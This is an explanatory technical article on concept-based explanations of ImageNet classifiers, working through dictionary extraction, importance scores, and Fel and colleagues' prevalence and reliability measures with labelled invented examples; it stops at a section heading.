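# Measuring the prevalence and reliability of visual concepts in explanations of an image classifier

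## Concepts, dictionaries and importance scores

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "lemon". It is easy to measure how many lemons a classifier recognises, but much harder to find out which visual patterns raise the lemon score and which of those patterns cause mistakes. Concept-based explanations attempt the harder task by describing a classifier's decisions through patterns in its internal computations that people can recognise and name.

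In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) applied such a method to the lemon class and found four patterns: the texture of the peel, the shape of a lemon wedge, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. They also looked at pictures that the classifier had wrongly called lemons. One showed an orange, and the pattern behind the mistake was the peel texture, which the two fruits share. Another showed a cathedral roof with a wedge-shaped structure.

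Attribution methods, which are older, produce heatmaps that mark the pixels with the most influence on a decision. A heatmap of the cathedral could highlight the roof, but the viewer would still have to guess what about the roof mattered. *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, presents an extraction method of the same name and applies it to a mistake by a ResNet50, a widely used neural network for images. The network had classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The method traced the decision to "dirt", which is common in shovel photographs, and to "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow.

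### Splitting the classifier

All these methods first split the network in two at one of its layers. The first part, h, takes an image x and computes the activations a = h(x), a list of p numbers. The second part, g, takes the activations and computes the class scores. The whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h. A class's logit is its raw score, before the network turns scores into probabilities.

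The cut can go anywhere, but most of these methods put it near the end. If it falls at the penultimate layer, just before the scores, then g is a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, plus a constant. This makes it easy to calculate how any change in the activations affects a logit.

A single activation often means little by itself, so the methods look for directions in the space of activations. A direction, called a "concept" here, is a vector of p numbers that describes a mixture of activations that tend to rise and fall together. Concepts come without names, so people look at the images or crops that express the direction most strongly and choose a name such as "peel texture". The name is their interpretation of the pictures and may be wrong.

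### Extracting a dictionary

To find the concepts of a class, take n images of it and stack their activations into a matrix A with n rows and p columns. An extraction method looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concepts v₁ to v_k, and together they make up the dictionary. Each row of U belongs to one image and holds its coefficients u₁ to u_k, which record how strongly each concept is present. For a single image the approximation reads a ≈ u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k. The method chooses U and V to make ‖A − UVᵀ‖² as small as it can, that is, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. (In the CRAFT paper the letters g and h have swapped places and the dictionary is W, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers together.)

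Suppose a layer has three activations, and a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn gives (1.1, 4.0, 0.9). The dictionary has two concepts, a dog's head (1, 0, 1) and grass (0, 1, 0). Adding one times the head vector to four times the grass vector gives (1, 4, 1), which is close to the photograph's activations.

Without further conditions, many pairs U and V would work equally well. Each extraction method adds its own conditions, and Fel and colleagues showed that the methods in use differ mainly in these. Signal processing researchers have long studied the underlying problem, which they call dictionary learning.

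K-Means, a clustering procedure, requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every picture belongs to exactly one concept and cannot be described as part peel and part wedge. The columns of V are the centres of the clusters. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) built their method ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) on K-Means in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*.

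Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the columns of V to have length one and be at right angles to one another, VᵀV = I. It puts no condition on U, so almost every concept has a nonzero coefficient in every image, and the coefficient may be negative. PCA also finds the directions along which images differ most, so it can miss a pattern they all share, such as the dog's head in a class of dogs.

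Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of U and V to be zero or more. Concepts can therefore add to one another but not cancel, which tends to yield parts of objects. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are in many image networks. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) uses NMF, and so does ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) present in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists ICE under PCA, but Zhang and colleagues compared K-Means, PCA and NMF and favoured NMF, so NMF is the better label.

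A sparse autoencoder trains a neural network ψ to compute the coefficients from the activations, U = ψ(A), and allows only a few nonzero coefficients in each row. It reconstructs the activations linearly from the coefficients, as the other three families do. Some versions cap the number of active concepts, while others, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes, penalize the size of the coefficients.

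Sparse autoencoders are the newest of the four families and became popular only after ACE, ICE and CRAFT had appeared. Their dictionaries can also be much larger. ACE starts from 25 clusters per class and Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts, whereas *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary with far more concepts than activations as the general case. Fel and colleagues write in *Archetypal SAE* that sparse autoencoders are attractive because they train with the ordinary tools of deep learning and so can handle very large datasets.

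A dictionary depends on both the network and the conditions chosen for extracting it, so two extraction methods can produce different dictionaries from the same images of lemons.

### Why importance needs a score of its own

The approximation A ≈ UVᵀ does not involve g. The extraction method selects directions that reconstruct the activations well, and such a direction can have almost no effect on the class score. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. The grass may fill half the picture and account for much of the activations, but the classifier may not need it to recognise the dog.

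The invented St Bernard example above shows how this can happen. Suppose the three activations have weights 3, 0.1 and 2 in the St Bernard logit, with no constant. The head has a coefficient of 1 and adds 1 × (3 + 2) = 5 to the logit. Grass has a coefficient of 4 and adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Grass therefore has the largest coefficient in the picture but little effect on the decision.

Real classifiers behave like this too. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, another ImageNet network, and found that asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van but has little importance for the class, while the lettering on the van matters a great deal. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey. Someone who expected classifiers to recognise basketball by the ball, and who looked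 only at the extracted concepts, would probably have found a ball among them and stopped there. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues treat this kind of confirmation bias as a major worry about the whole approach, because a concept that makes sense to people may not be one that the network uses.

Concept-based methods therefore have a second step that gives each concept an importance score. In the 2023 framework, the rebuilt activations uVᵀ replace the real ones as input to g, and the score φ_i measures how the class's logit responds to changes in the coefficient u_i. A heatmap applies the same idea to pixels instead of concepts.

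Importance can refer to one image or to a whole class, and the two are easily confused. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for a single prediction and global if it covers an entire class or model. Most of the early methods reported global importance, with one number per concept per class. This is a convenient summary but of limited use for studying mistakes. For example, peel texture is the leading concept for lemons as a class, but the wedge shape was responsible for the mistake on the cathedral roof, and a class-level ranking would not show this.

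### From hand-picked concepts to the 2023 framework

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) introduced the first concept-based method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV tests concepts chosen by a person and does not extract any itself. The person picks a concept, such as "striped", collects example images of it along with some random images, and then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score for zebras is the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small nudge of the activations along that vector would raise the zebra logit.

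Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. Even with this test, the score counts only the direction of the effect, not its size, so a concept that raises the logit very slightly in every photograph gets a perfect 1.

The larger limitation is that somebody has to think of the concept first. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) points out that networks often pick up shortcuts that surprise researchers, and that a method that tests only anticipated concepts will miss the others. For example, a researcher studying how a network recognises shovels would be unlikely to collect photographs of ski pants.

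ACE removes the need for hand-picked concepts. It cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, and clusters the segments' activations with K-Means. It then keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and drops clusters that are too small or that come from only a few images. Finally, it ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

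Zhang and colleagues objected that ACE discards information and offers no good way to get from the explanation back to a prediction. Their method, ICE, factorises the activations at every position of a late layer, so it can rebuild them from the concepts and run the rest of the network on the result. ICE also splits a single image's score into contributions from its concepts, which makes it an early source of local importance scores.

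CRAFT followed in 2023. It uses random crops instead of ACE's segments, because the filler around those segments can distort the activations, and it averages the activations over all positions. It takes the images that the classifier assigned to a class, whatever their true label, because the aim is to understand the model and using only correct classifications would hide its failures. For importance, it replaces TCAV's gradients, which can be noisy, with Sobol indices, another global measure. To compute them, it multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score involves the concept in question.

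The CRAFT paper also criticizes ICE on the grounds that it would count grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as two concepts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' own description of ICE, in which all positions share one dictionary and only the coefficients vary by position.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues published their framework in the same year. They showed that almost any attribution method can supply the importance score φ_i, and can do so for each image separately. Their own analysis used NMF at the penultimate layer and a gradient-based score, Integrated Gradients. To summarize thousands of local scores for a class, they proposed two numbers for each concept. Prevalence is the share of the class's images in which the concept is dominant, meaning that it has the highest importance score of all the concepts in that image. Reliability is the classifier's mean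 accuracy on the images in which the concept is dominant.

Fel and colleagues report that the peel texture is the dominant concept in 90% of the lemon images, so the other three concepts together can be dominant in at most 10%. One of these three, the pile of round yellow objects, has a reliability of only 40%, but it can be dominant in only a small part of the class.

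## Finding the dominant concept and computing prevalence

The figure of 90% that Fel and colleagues report for lemon peel comes from a count of images. Anyone who can run a classifier and read its weights can produce the same kind of figure for another class:

1. Collect n images of the class. They can be images that carry the class's label or images that the classifier assigns to the class, a choice that matters most for reliability.
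2. Pass each image through h and record its activations at the penultimate layer.
3. Stack the activations into the matrix A, choose a number of concepts k, and fit NMF. This gives the dictionary V and the coefficients u₁ to u_k of every image.
4. Compute the importance score φ_i of every concept in every image.
5. Mark the concept with the highest score in each image as dominant.
6. For each concept, count the images in which it is dominant and divide by n.

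As a formula, with |…| for the number of images in a set:

prevalence_i = |{x : φ_i(x) > φ_j(x) for every other concept j}| / n

In the code they released for CRAFT, Fel and colleagues advise using at least 500 images of a class, and their example uses 10 concepts and 64-pixel crops. CRAFT fits the dictionary V to crops, so the coefficients for whole images must be computed separately. With V fixed, an image's coefficients are the non-negative numbers u₁ to u_k that minimize ‖a − uVᵀ‖². A single multiplication can't produce these coefficients from the activations, so the computer has to solve a small optimization problem for each image.

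Every image has one dominant concept, apart from exact ties, so the concept prevalences for a class add up to 100%. A concept's prevalence therefore depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary and how many there are. If NMF splits the peel texture into two similar concepts, each may get only part of the 90%, even though the classifier has not changed.

The word "prevalence" can also be misleading. Fel and colleagues measure how often a concept is dominant, although they describe a prevalent concept as one that appears very frequently. Ghorbani and colleagues found that asphalt appeared in almost every picture of a police van but was almost always unimportant. Its prevalence by Fel and colleagues' measure would be near zero, despite how often it appears.

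### The importance score at the last layer

Step 4 is simple at the penultimate layer, because the rest of the network is only a weighted sum. Write w for the p weights of the class and b for its constant. The logit is then

y = aᵀw + b

Now replace the activations with their approximation, a ≈ u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k:

y ≈ u₁(v₁ᵀw) + … + u_k(v_kᵀw) + b

Apart from the constant, each term belongs to a single concept, and that term is the concept's importance score:

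φ_i = u_i v_iᵀw

One unit of the concept adds v_iᵀw to the logit. This amount depends on the class but not on the image. The coefficient u_i is the number of units in the image. In the invented St Bernard example, one unit of the dog's head added 5 to the logit and one unit of grass added 0.1.

Doubling every number in v_i and halving every u_i leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so the length of a concept's vector is a matter of convention. This rescaling changes both u_i and v_iᵀw but not their product. Ranking concepts by the product therefore gives the same order however the software scales the vectors, while a ranking by either factor alone could change.

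The concept scores do not account for the whole logit. They leave out the constant b, which is the same for every image and so does not contribute to differences in the logit between images. They also leave out the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This part still contributes to the classifier's real logit, so the equation is only approximate (≈).

Fel and colleagues computed their scores with Integrated Gradients, which leads to the same formula. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. It draws a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each coordinate. In the concept version the inputs are the coefficients and the baseline is zero, an image with no concepts in it:

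φ_i = u_i × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂u_i (at the point αu) dα

The gradient of a weighted sum is constant, so its average along the line is v_iᵀw and the score is u_i v_iᵀw.

The appendix of the 2023 paper gives ½ u_i v_iᵀw instead, but the ½ is a mistake. The derivation there differentiates the logit at αu with respect to u, which introduces an extra factor of α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. The definition uses the gradient at the point αu, which has no such factor. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives the linear case and gets the weight times the distance from the baseline, with no ½. The ½ also violates completeness, the property of Integrated Gradients that the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Here that difference is the sum of all the u_i v_iᵀw, and scores half as large would add up to only half of it.

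Halving every score doesn't affect prevalence, because the highest score stays highest, but it would mislead someone who compared the scores with the size of the logit. The error may well be only in the printed derivation, because in their experiments Fel and colleagues approximated the integral with gradients at 30 points along the line, and at this layer the average of those gradients is exactly v_iᵀw.

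### Prevalence and share of the logit

Suppose a lemon class has three concepts and three photographs, with these invented importance scores:

| | Peel | Wedge | Pile | Dominant concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Peel |
| Photograph 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | Peel |
| Photograph 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Pile |
| **Prevalence** | 67% | 0% | 33% | |
| **Share of the summed logit** | 54% | 26% | 21% | |

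Peel is dominant in two photographs out of three, pile in one, and wedge in none. For the share of the logit, add up each column and divide by the total of all the scores. The columns come to 6.5, 3.1 and 2.5, and the total is 12.1. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding, and the constant b is left out.)

The two measures rank wedge and pile differently. Wedge contributes more to the lemon score than pile does, yet its prevalence is zero. In a more extreme class, every photograph might have a peel score of 2.0 and a wedge score of 1.9. Wedge would then supply 49% of the logit and still have a prevalence of 0%, as would any concept that always comes second, however much it contributes. This matters when looking for shortcuts, because a background pattern that helps a little in every image rarely comes first.

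The share of the logit can also hide differences between images. At the last layer it can be computed from averages, as the mean coefficient of a concept times v_iᵀw, divided by the sum of these products over all concepts, and two very different patterns can have the same average. Pile supplies 48% of the score in photograph 3 and around 10% in the other two, but its overall share of 21% could also result from supplying about a fifth of the score in every photograph. Prevalence picks out photograph 3 because it uses the scores of each image separately.

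Prevalence is also sensitive to near ties. Peel scores only 0.1 higher than wedge in photograph 2, and pile scores only 0.1 higher than peel in photograph 3. If the wedge score in photograph 2 were 2.1 instead of 1.9, all three concepts would have a prevalence of 33%. If instead the peel score in photograph 3 were 1.7, peel would have a prevalence of 100%. A change of 0.2 in one score can therefore move peel's prevalence to either 33% or 100%, while its share of the logit stays between 53% and 55%. Over hundreds of images, these changes in the dominant concept partly cancel out, but they may not if two concepts have similar scores throughout the class.

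It takes little extra work to report, next to each prevalence, how many images had a runner-up concept within 10% of the winner. In the table, two of the three images did, which is a good reason not to rely on the 67%.

### How the importance method changes the answer

Fel and colleagues list nine methods for computing φ_i, all adapted from heatmap methods, and derive formulas for seven of them at the last layer. The other two are Sobol indices, whose formula is easy to derive, and HSIC. The table includes Sobol indices but not HSIC. In the table's last two rows, φ_i stands for u_i v_iᵀw.

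| Method | What it measures | Score at the last layer | Result for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change in u_i | v_iᵀw | One concept gets 100% |
| SmoothGrad | The gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the coefficients | v_iᵀw | One concept gets 100% |
| VarGrad | The variance of the gradient over those copies | 0 | All concepts tie |
| Gradient × Input | The gradient times u_i | u_i v_iᵀw | As in the procedure above |
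| Integrated Gradients from zero | The average gradient on the way from zero, times u_i | u_i v_iᵀw | As in the procedure above |
| Occlusion | The drop in the logit when u_i becomes zero | u_i v_iᵀw | As in the procedure above |
| RISE | The average logit under random masks that keep concept i | b + ½(φ₁ + … + φ_k + φ_i) | Same ranking |
| Sobol indices | Concept i's part in the variance under random masks | φ_i² / (φ₁² + … + φ_k²) | Same ranking if no score is negative |

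Several methods coincide here, as they do for any weighted sum. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that Gradient × Input, Occlusion and two other methods all give weight times input on a linear model. Deeper in the network the methods can disagree, so the dominant concept may depend on which one the researcher picked.

The plain gradient fails even at the last layer. Since v_iᵀw is the same for every image, the concept with the largest v_iᵀw is dominant in every image and has a prevalence of 100%. In the St Bernard example, if a photograph shows the dog from behind with no head in view, the head's coefficient is 0, so it adds nothing to the logit. But its gradient is still 5, so it would count as dominant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes between a linear model's weight, which is a global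 attribution, and the weight times the input, which is a local one. Computing prevalence requires local scores, but the plain gradient at this layer is global.

In his thesis, Fel describes TCAV as the concept version of the plain gradient. At the last layer, a small step along a concept changes the logit by the same amount in every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, unless the effect is exactly zero. The score therefore cannot show which images of a class depend on which concept.

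#### Negative contributions

NMF keeps the coefficients and the concept vectors at zero or above, but the classifier's weights can be negative, so v_iᵀw can be too. A concept with a negative v_iᵀw lowers the logit in every image where it appears. It cannot be dominant as long as another concept has a positive score, so it does not count toward the prevalence figures even if it causes the classifier to miss many lemons.

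Choosing the concept with the highest score makes little sense when no score is positive. If an image has scores of 0, −0.4 and −1.2, the rule selects the concept that scored 0, which is probably absent from the image. It is better to record such an image as having no dominant concept, although the prevalences will then add up to slightly less than 100%. Negative scores also make shares of the logit hard to interpret. Summed scores of 3, 2 and −1 give shares of 75%, 50% and −25%, which can't be read as parts of a whole.

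Sobol indices ignore the sign of a concept's contribution. The independent random numbers that multiply the coefficients each have a variance of 1/12, so concept i adds φ_i²/12 to the variance of the logit, and its index is its share of the total variance. If one concept raises the logit by 1.5 and another lowers it by 2.0, their indices are 36% and 64%, and the concept that lowers the logit is dominant. This may be what a researcher wants when studying lemons that the classifier failed to recognise. But prevalence is supposed to show which pattern the classifier mainly relies on when it calls something a lemon, and the signed score is better for that.

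#### The baseline and the rival class

The dominant concept can change with the baseline used in Integrated Gradients. Fel and colleagues used a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the average lemon, each concept's score becomes its contribution minus its average contribution over the class. The averages over the three photographs are 2.17 for peel, 1.03 for wedge and 0.83 for pile. Peel is then dominant in photograph 1, wedge in photograph 2 (where it is 0.87 above its average) and pile in photograph 3, so each concept has a prevalence of 33%. Both calculations are correct. With a zero baseline, the dominant concept is the one that contributes most to the image's score, and with an average baseline, it is the one that most raises that score above a typical lemon's.

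Researchers also have to choose which output to explain. A high lemon logit does not guarantee that the classifier answers "lemon", because the orange logit may be higher. Suppose the concepts in photograph 1 add 2.8, 0.1 and 0.6 to the orange logit, compared with 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to the lemon logit. Peel adds by far the most to the lemon logit, but it adds almost as much to the orange logit. The difference between the two logits comes mainly from wedge, which adds 0.9 to it, while peel adds 0.2. To explain why the classifier chose lemon over orange, researchers can replace w with the lemon weights minus the orange weights and run the same procedure. The appendix to Fel and colleagues' paper permits signals other than a logit as the output to explain.

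### The strategic cluster graph

Prevalence counts only the dominant concept in each image. To keep more information, Fel and colleagues draw a "strategic cluster graph". They treat each image's k importance scores as coordinates and use UMAP, which plots points with many coordinates in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Each image is a dot coloured by its dominant concept. For the lemon class, the graph has one very large cluster, where peel texture is the dominant concept, and three smaller groups.

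Neighbouring dots are images that the classifier scored for similar reasons, though they may not look alike or even have similar activations. In the invented St Bernard class, for example, one photograph might have coefficients of 1 for the head and 4 for grass, and another, taken indoors, 1 for the head and 0 for grass. Their coefficients are 4 apart, but their importance scores, (5, 0.4) and (5, 0), are only 0.4 apart, so the two images are close together on the graph. This is because importance scores scale each difference by how much it affects the class.

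A near tie is also easier to notice in the picture than in a table of prevalences. An image like photograph 2, where peel is only slightly ahead of wedge, would tend to lie near the border between the two colours. But UMAP preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so the area of a cluster and the gap between two clusters are poor guides to quantity. The 90% comes from the count in step 6, which does not use the picture.

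Fel and colleagues also show the graphs for espresso and zucchini. A ResNet50 has five main strategies for espresso: the coffee in the cup, which is the predominant one, bubbles and foam on the coffee, latte art, transparent cups with foam and black liquid, and the handle of the cup. The handle is surprising because many cups with handles contain tea. It has its own colour in the graph, so it must be the dominant concept in at least some of the pictures. The strategies for zucchini are a zucchini in a vegetable garden, the corolla of the flower, slices, the spotted pattern on the skin, and stacked zucchini. Some of these concern the vegetable itself, and others concern how people grow it or arrange it for a photograph. A classifier that relies on the garden may do well on photographs taken in gardens and badly on those taken in supermarkets, but confirming this would require testing its accuracy.

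The lemon and espresso results are stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking concepts because they come from the classifier's own scores. But if the peel concept also responds to the colour yellow, for example, then it is still dominant in 90% of the images, but the label "peel texture" is partly wrong.

### Lens

Running the procedure on every ImageNet class produces more graphs than fit in a paper, so members of the same group built a website. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* has a page for each of the 1,000 classes, showing the ten concepts most important to a ResNet50 for that class. Each concept has a synthetic image that expresses it strongly, and a click shows the crops from real photographs that activate it most. The description of the espresso page lists black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and the handle, and labels the handle a bias.

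According to *LENS Method*, the page that explains the site, the concepts come from CRAFT and from images that the classifier assigned to the class. The cluster graph works as in the 2023 paper, except that a concept gets a colour only if it is the most important one in at least 10 images. This keeps the graph readable, but 10 images are 2% of a class with 500 images and 1% of a class with 1,000, so a concept that is most important in the same share of images could get a colour in a large class but not in a small one. The rule also sets no minimum for how much more important the top concept must be than the next one.

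The percentages on the site are shares of the logit, not prevalences. Fel and Serre explain in *LENS Project*, the repository behind the site, that an importance of 0.30 means that the concept contributes 30% of the summed logits of all the images classified as that class. A page therefore ranks its concepts by share of the logit but colours its dots by dominance. In the three-photograph example, wedge would rank second in the list with 26% but would have no colour, because it dominates none of the photographs. A reader who took the 26% for a prevalence would wrongly expect wedge to dominate some of the lemons. Showing both measures is useful because a high share without a colour indicates a concept that often ranks second in individual images but never first.

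Lens also shows how close the concepts of a class are, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This helps with split concepts. If two neighbouring concepts each have a modest prevalence and their crops look the same, it makes sense to check their combined prevalence before concluding that neither matters much. The simplest way is to add their scores within each image and repeat the count. Adding the two prevalences instead can underestimate the combined prevalence, because in some images a third concept may score higher than either of the two but lower than their sum.

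Prevalence is harder to compare between classes. CRAFT extracts a separate dictionary of concepts for every class, and Fel notes that Lens contains over 10,000 concepts in all, far more than the number of activations in the layer. The peel texture in the lemon class and a peel texture in the orange class are therefore different vectors, and their prevalences are measured against different sets of competing concepts. A prevalence of 40% in one class and 20% in another does not show that the classifier relies on the pattern twice as much in the first.

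Serre Lab's *LeafLineage* applies the same format to a more specialised classifier, a network that sorts leaves into 142 classes. For Betulaceae, the birch family, it lists the concepts "stem", "leaf blade + midrib" and "leaf blade". Judging by their names, the last two overlap, so it would be worth checking whether small differences between them decide which one is dominant in a given leaf.

### Grouping images by all their scores

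A researcher can also group images by all their concept importance scores instead of by the dominant concept alone. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). They call the scores relevances and compute them with standard attribution methods, including Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer. They treat each neuron as a concept instead of using an NMF dictionary, so the concepts reconstruct the activations exactly.

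PCX collects the relevance vectors ν of a class's training images and fits a Gaussian mixture to them. A Gaussian mixture is a sum of bell-shaped clouds of points:

p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each cloud has a centre μ, a matrix Σ that describes its width and slant, and a weight λ. The weights add up to 1. Dreyer and colleagues treat each cloud as one of the classifier's strategies for the class and call it a prototype. They illustrate it with the training image nearest its centre. They assign a new image to the prototype under which its relevance vector is most likely.

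The weight λ is the closest counterpart to prevalence, since it measures how much of the class belongs to a prototype. However, grouping images by prototype can give quite different groups from grouping them by dominant concept. Two lemons with scores of (2.0, 1.9, 0.4) and (1.9, 2.0, 0.4) for peel, wedge and pile have different dominant concepts, but PCX would almost certainly put them together because their scores are so similar. A lemon with scores of (3.0, 1.0, 0.5) has the same dominant concept as the first but could belong to another prototype. An image that lies between two prototypes counts partly towards each weight, so near ties do not make the weights change abruptly.

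PCX can measure how an image differs from its group. Subtracting the centre μ from the image's vector gives one number per concept, positive if the classifier used the concept more than usual and negative if it used it less. In Dreyer and colleagues' example of a flamingo, the "feather" concept was about as relevant as in the prototype and "water" was overused. "Red color" was underused, which the dominant concept alone would not have shown.

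Dreyer and colleagues examined the prototypes of many ImageNet classes and found several problems in the data. One prototype of "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, and one of "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, consisted of buses. Other prototypes consisted of dogs with tennis balls, cats in buckets or boxes, and lynxes or white wolves photographed through a fence. Measuring prevalence could miss the tennis balls. If the dog's head contributes more than the ball in each of these pictures, the ball is never dominant and has a prevalence of zero. The images still form a group because they share an unusually high score for the ball.

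They also compared relevances with raw activations, using UMAP plots of eight ImageNet classes of cats and their relatives and a VGG-16, an older image network. The classes separated more cleanly by relevance. This supports Fel and colleagues' decision to plot importance scores only indirectly, because the test looked at separation between classes, while a strategic cluster graph shows differences within a single class.

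To get this added detail, the researcher has to choose the number of clouds in advance, just as with the number of concepts in NMF. A full matrix Σ has 55 separate entries for 10 concepts but 125,250 for 500 neurons, which is far too many to estimate from the images of a single class, so Σ has to be simplified when neurons are used as concepts. A prototype is also harder to name than a dominant concept. Someone can check the claim "peel texture is dominant" against a few crops, but a prototype is a pattern of high and low scores across all the concepts, and two people who look at the same typical image may disagree about what the images in the group have in common.

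## Computing reliability and reading it correctly

Prevalence comes from the importance scores alone, so it does not depend on whether the classifier gave the right answer. A concept could be dominant in 90% of a class's images while the classifier gets half of them wrong. That is what Fel and colleagues' reliability measures. As a formula:

reliability_i = (images where concept i is dominant and the classifier is correct) / (images where concept i is dominant)

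An answer normally counts as correct if the class with the highest score matches the label. ImageNet researchers also use a more lenient rule, top-5 accuracy, which accepts an answer if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The paper mentions only "mean classification accuracy", so anyone who repeats the calculation should state which rule they used.

The other concepts are still present in these images. In photograph 3 of the invented example above, pile scored 1.6 and peel 1.5. The photograph counts towards the reliability of pile even though peel contributed almost as much to the logit. The reliability of pile is therefore the whole classifier's accuracy on this group of images, not its accuracy from pile alone. Researchers can measure accuracy from pile alone only by removing the other concepts.

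"Reliability" can mislead because Fel and colleagues don't use it as psychologists or weather forecasters do. In psychology, a reliable test gives the same result when repeated. In weather forecasting, forecasts are reliable if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A concept could have a reliability of 95% in Fel and colleagues' sense and still disappear when someone runs NMF again on different images. The paper has a separate measure, called stability, for whether concepts reappear.

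### An example with 200 lemons

Suppose a researcher has 200 images with the label "lemon" and finds the dominant concept in each. All the numbers here are invented:

| Dominant concept | Images | Correct | Errors | Prevalence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 150 | 138 | 12 | 75% | 92% |
| Wedge | 30 | 27 | 3 | 15% | 90% |
| Pile | 20 | 8 | 12 | 10% | 40% |
| **All** | **200** | **173** | **27** | **100%** | **86.5%** |

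The last row follows from the rows above it. Write n for the number of images in the class, n_i for the number in which concept i is dominant, and c_i for the number of those that the classifier gets right. Then

prevalence_i × reliability_i = (n_i / n) × (c_i / n_i) = c_i / n

The n_i cancels, which leaves the share of images in the class that are classified correctly and have concept i as their dominant concept. Adding these shares over all the concepts gives the number of correct images divided by n, which is the classifier's accuracy on the class. In the table, that is 69% + 13.5% + 4% = 86.5%.

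The identity holds because every image has exactly one dominant concept. Any images without a positive score have no dominant concept and need their own row. The identity also helps check published figures. If the reported reliabilities for a class are 92%, 90% and 40%, but the classifier's reported accuracy on that class is 95%, there must be a mistake, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

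Prevalence and reliability decompose accuracy, as the identity shows, although Fel and colleagues describe them as a decomposition of a concept's global importance. The two measures can't be combined to recover a concept's share of the logit. Wedge has 26% of the logit in the three-photograph example, but its prevalence is zero, so its reliability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The same counts show where the errors are. A concept's share of the errors is

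prevalence_i × (1 − reliability_i) / (1 − accuracy)

Pile's share of the errors is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.135, or 44%. Pile is dominant in only a tenth of the images but accounts for 12 of the 27 errors. Peel also accounts for 12, despite its reliability of 92%, because it is dominant in many more images.

Whether to focus on peel or pile depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to look at errors should start with pile, where 12 of the 20 pictures are errors, because finding 12 errors in peel would mean searching through 150 pictures. For someone who wants to raise the accuracy on the class, a small improvement on peel is worth as much as a large one on pile. Raising the reliability of peel from 92% to 96% would add 3 percentage points to that accuracy, as would raising the reliability of pile from 40% to 70%.

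### Labelled images or predicted images

All 200 images in the table are labeled "lemon", so the classifier is correct when it predicts "lemon". Reliability here is therefore recall, the share of lemon images that the classifier labels correctly.

A researcher could instead collect the images that the classifier predicted to be lemons, whatever their labels. Reliability is then the share of these predictions that match the label, which is called precision.

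The two can be far apart. Suppose the classifier also sees images of other classes and calls 39 of them lemons, and the researcher keeps the same dictionary:

| Dominant concept | Predicted as lemon | Actual lemons | Reliability over predicted images | Reliability over labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 172 | 138 | 80% | 92% |
| Wedge | 30 | 27 | 90% | 90% |
| Pile | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
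| **All** | **212** | **173** | **82%** | **86.5%** |

Pile has a reliability of 80% instead of 40% because this calculation leaves out the 12 lemons that the classifier missed and adds two images of something else, perhaps tennis balls, that it called "lemon". Both calculations include the same 8 correct lemons. The classifier misses most lemons in piles, but when it calls a pile "lemon", it is usually right. Peel has the opposite problem. It has the highest reliability over labelled images, but 34 of the 39 false alarms are peel images, perhaps mostly oranges.

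Prevalence changes too, because the 212 images are a different set. Peel is now dominant in 81% of them, wedge in 14% and pile in 5%. The identity still holds, but the sum now equals the precision of the class, 82%, not its accuracy on lemons.

#### What the paper and the code use

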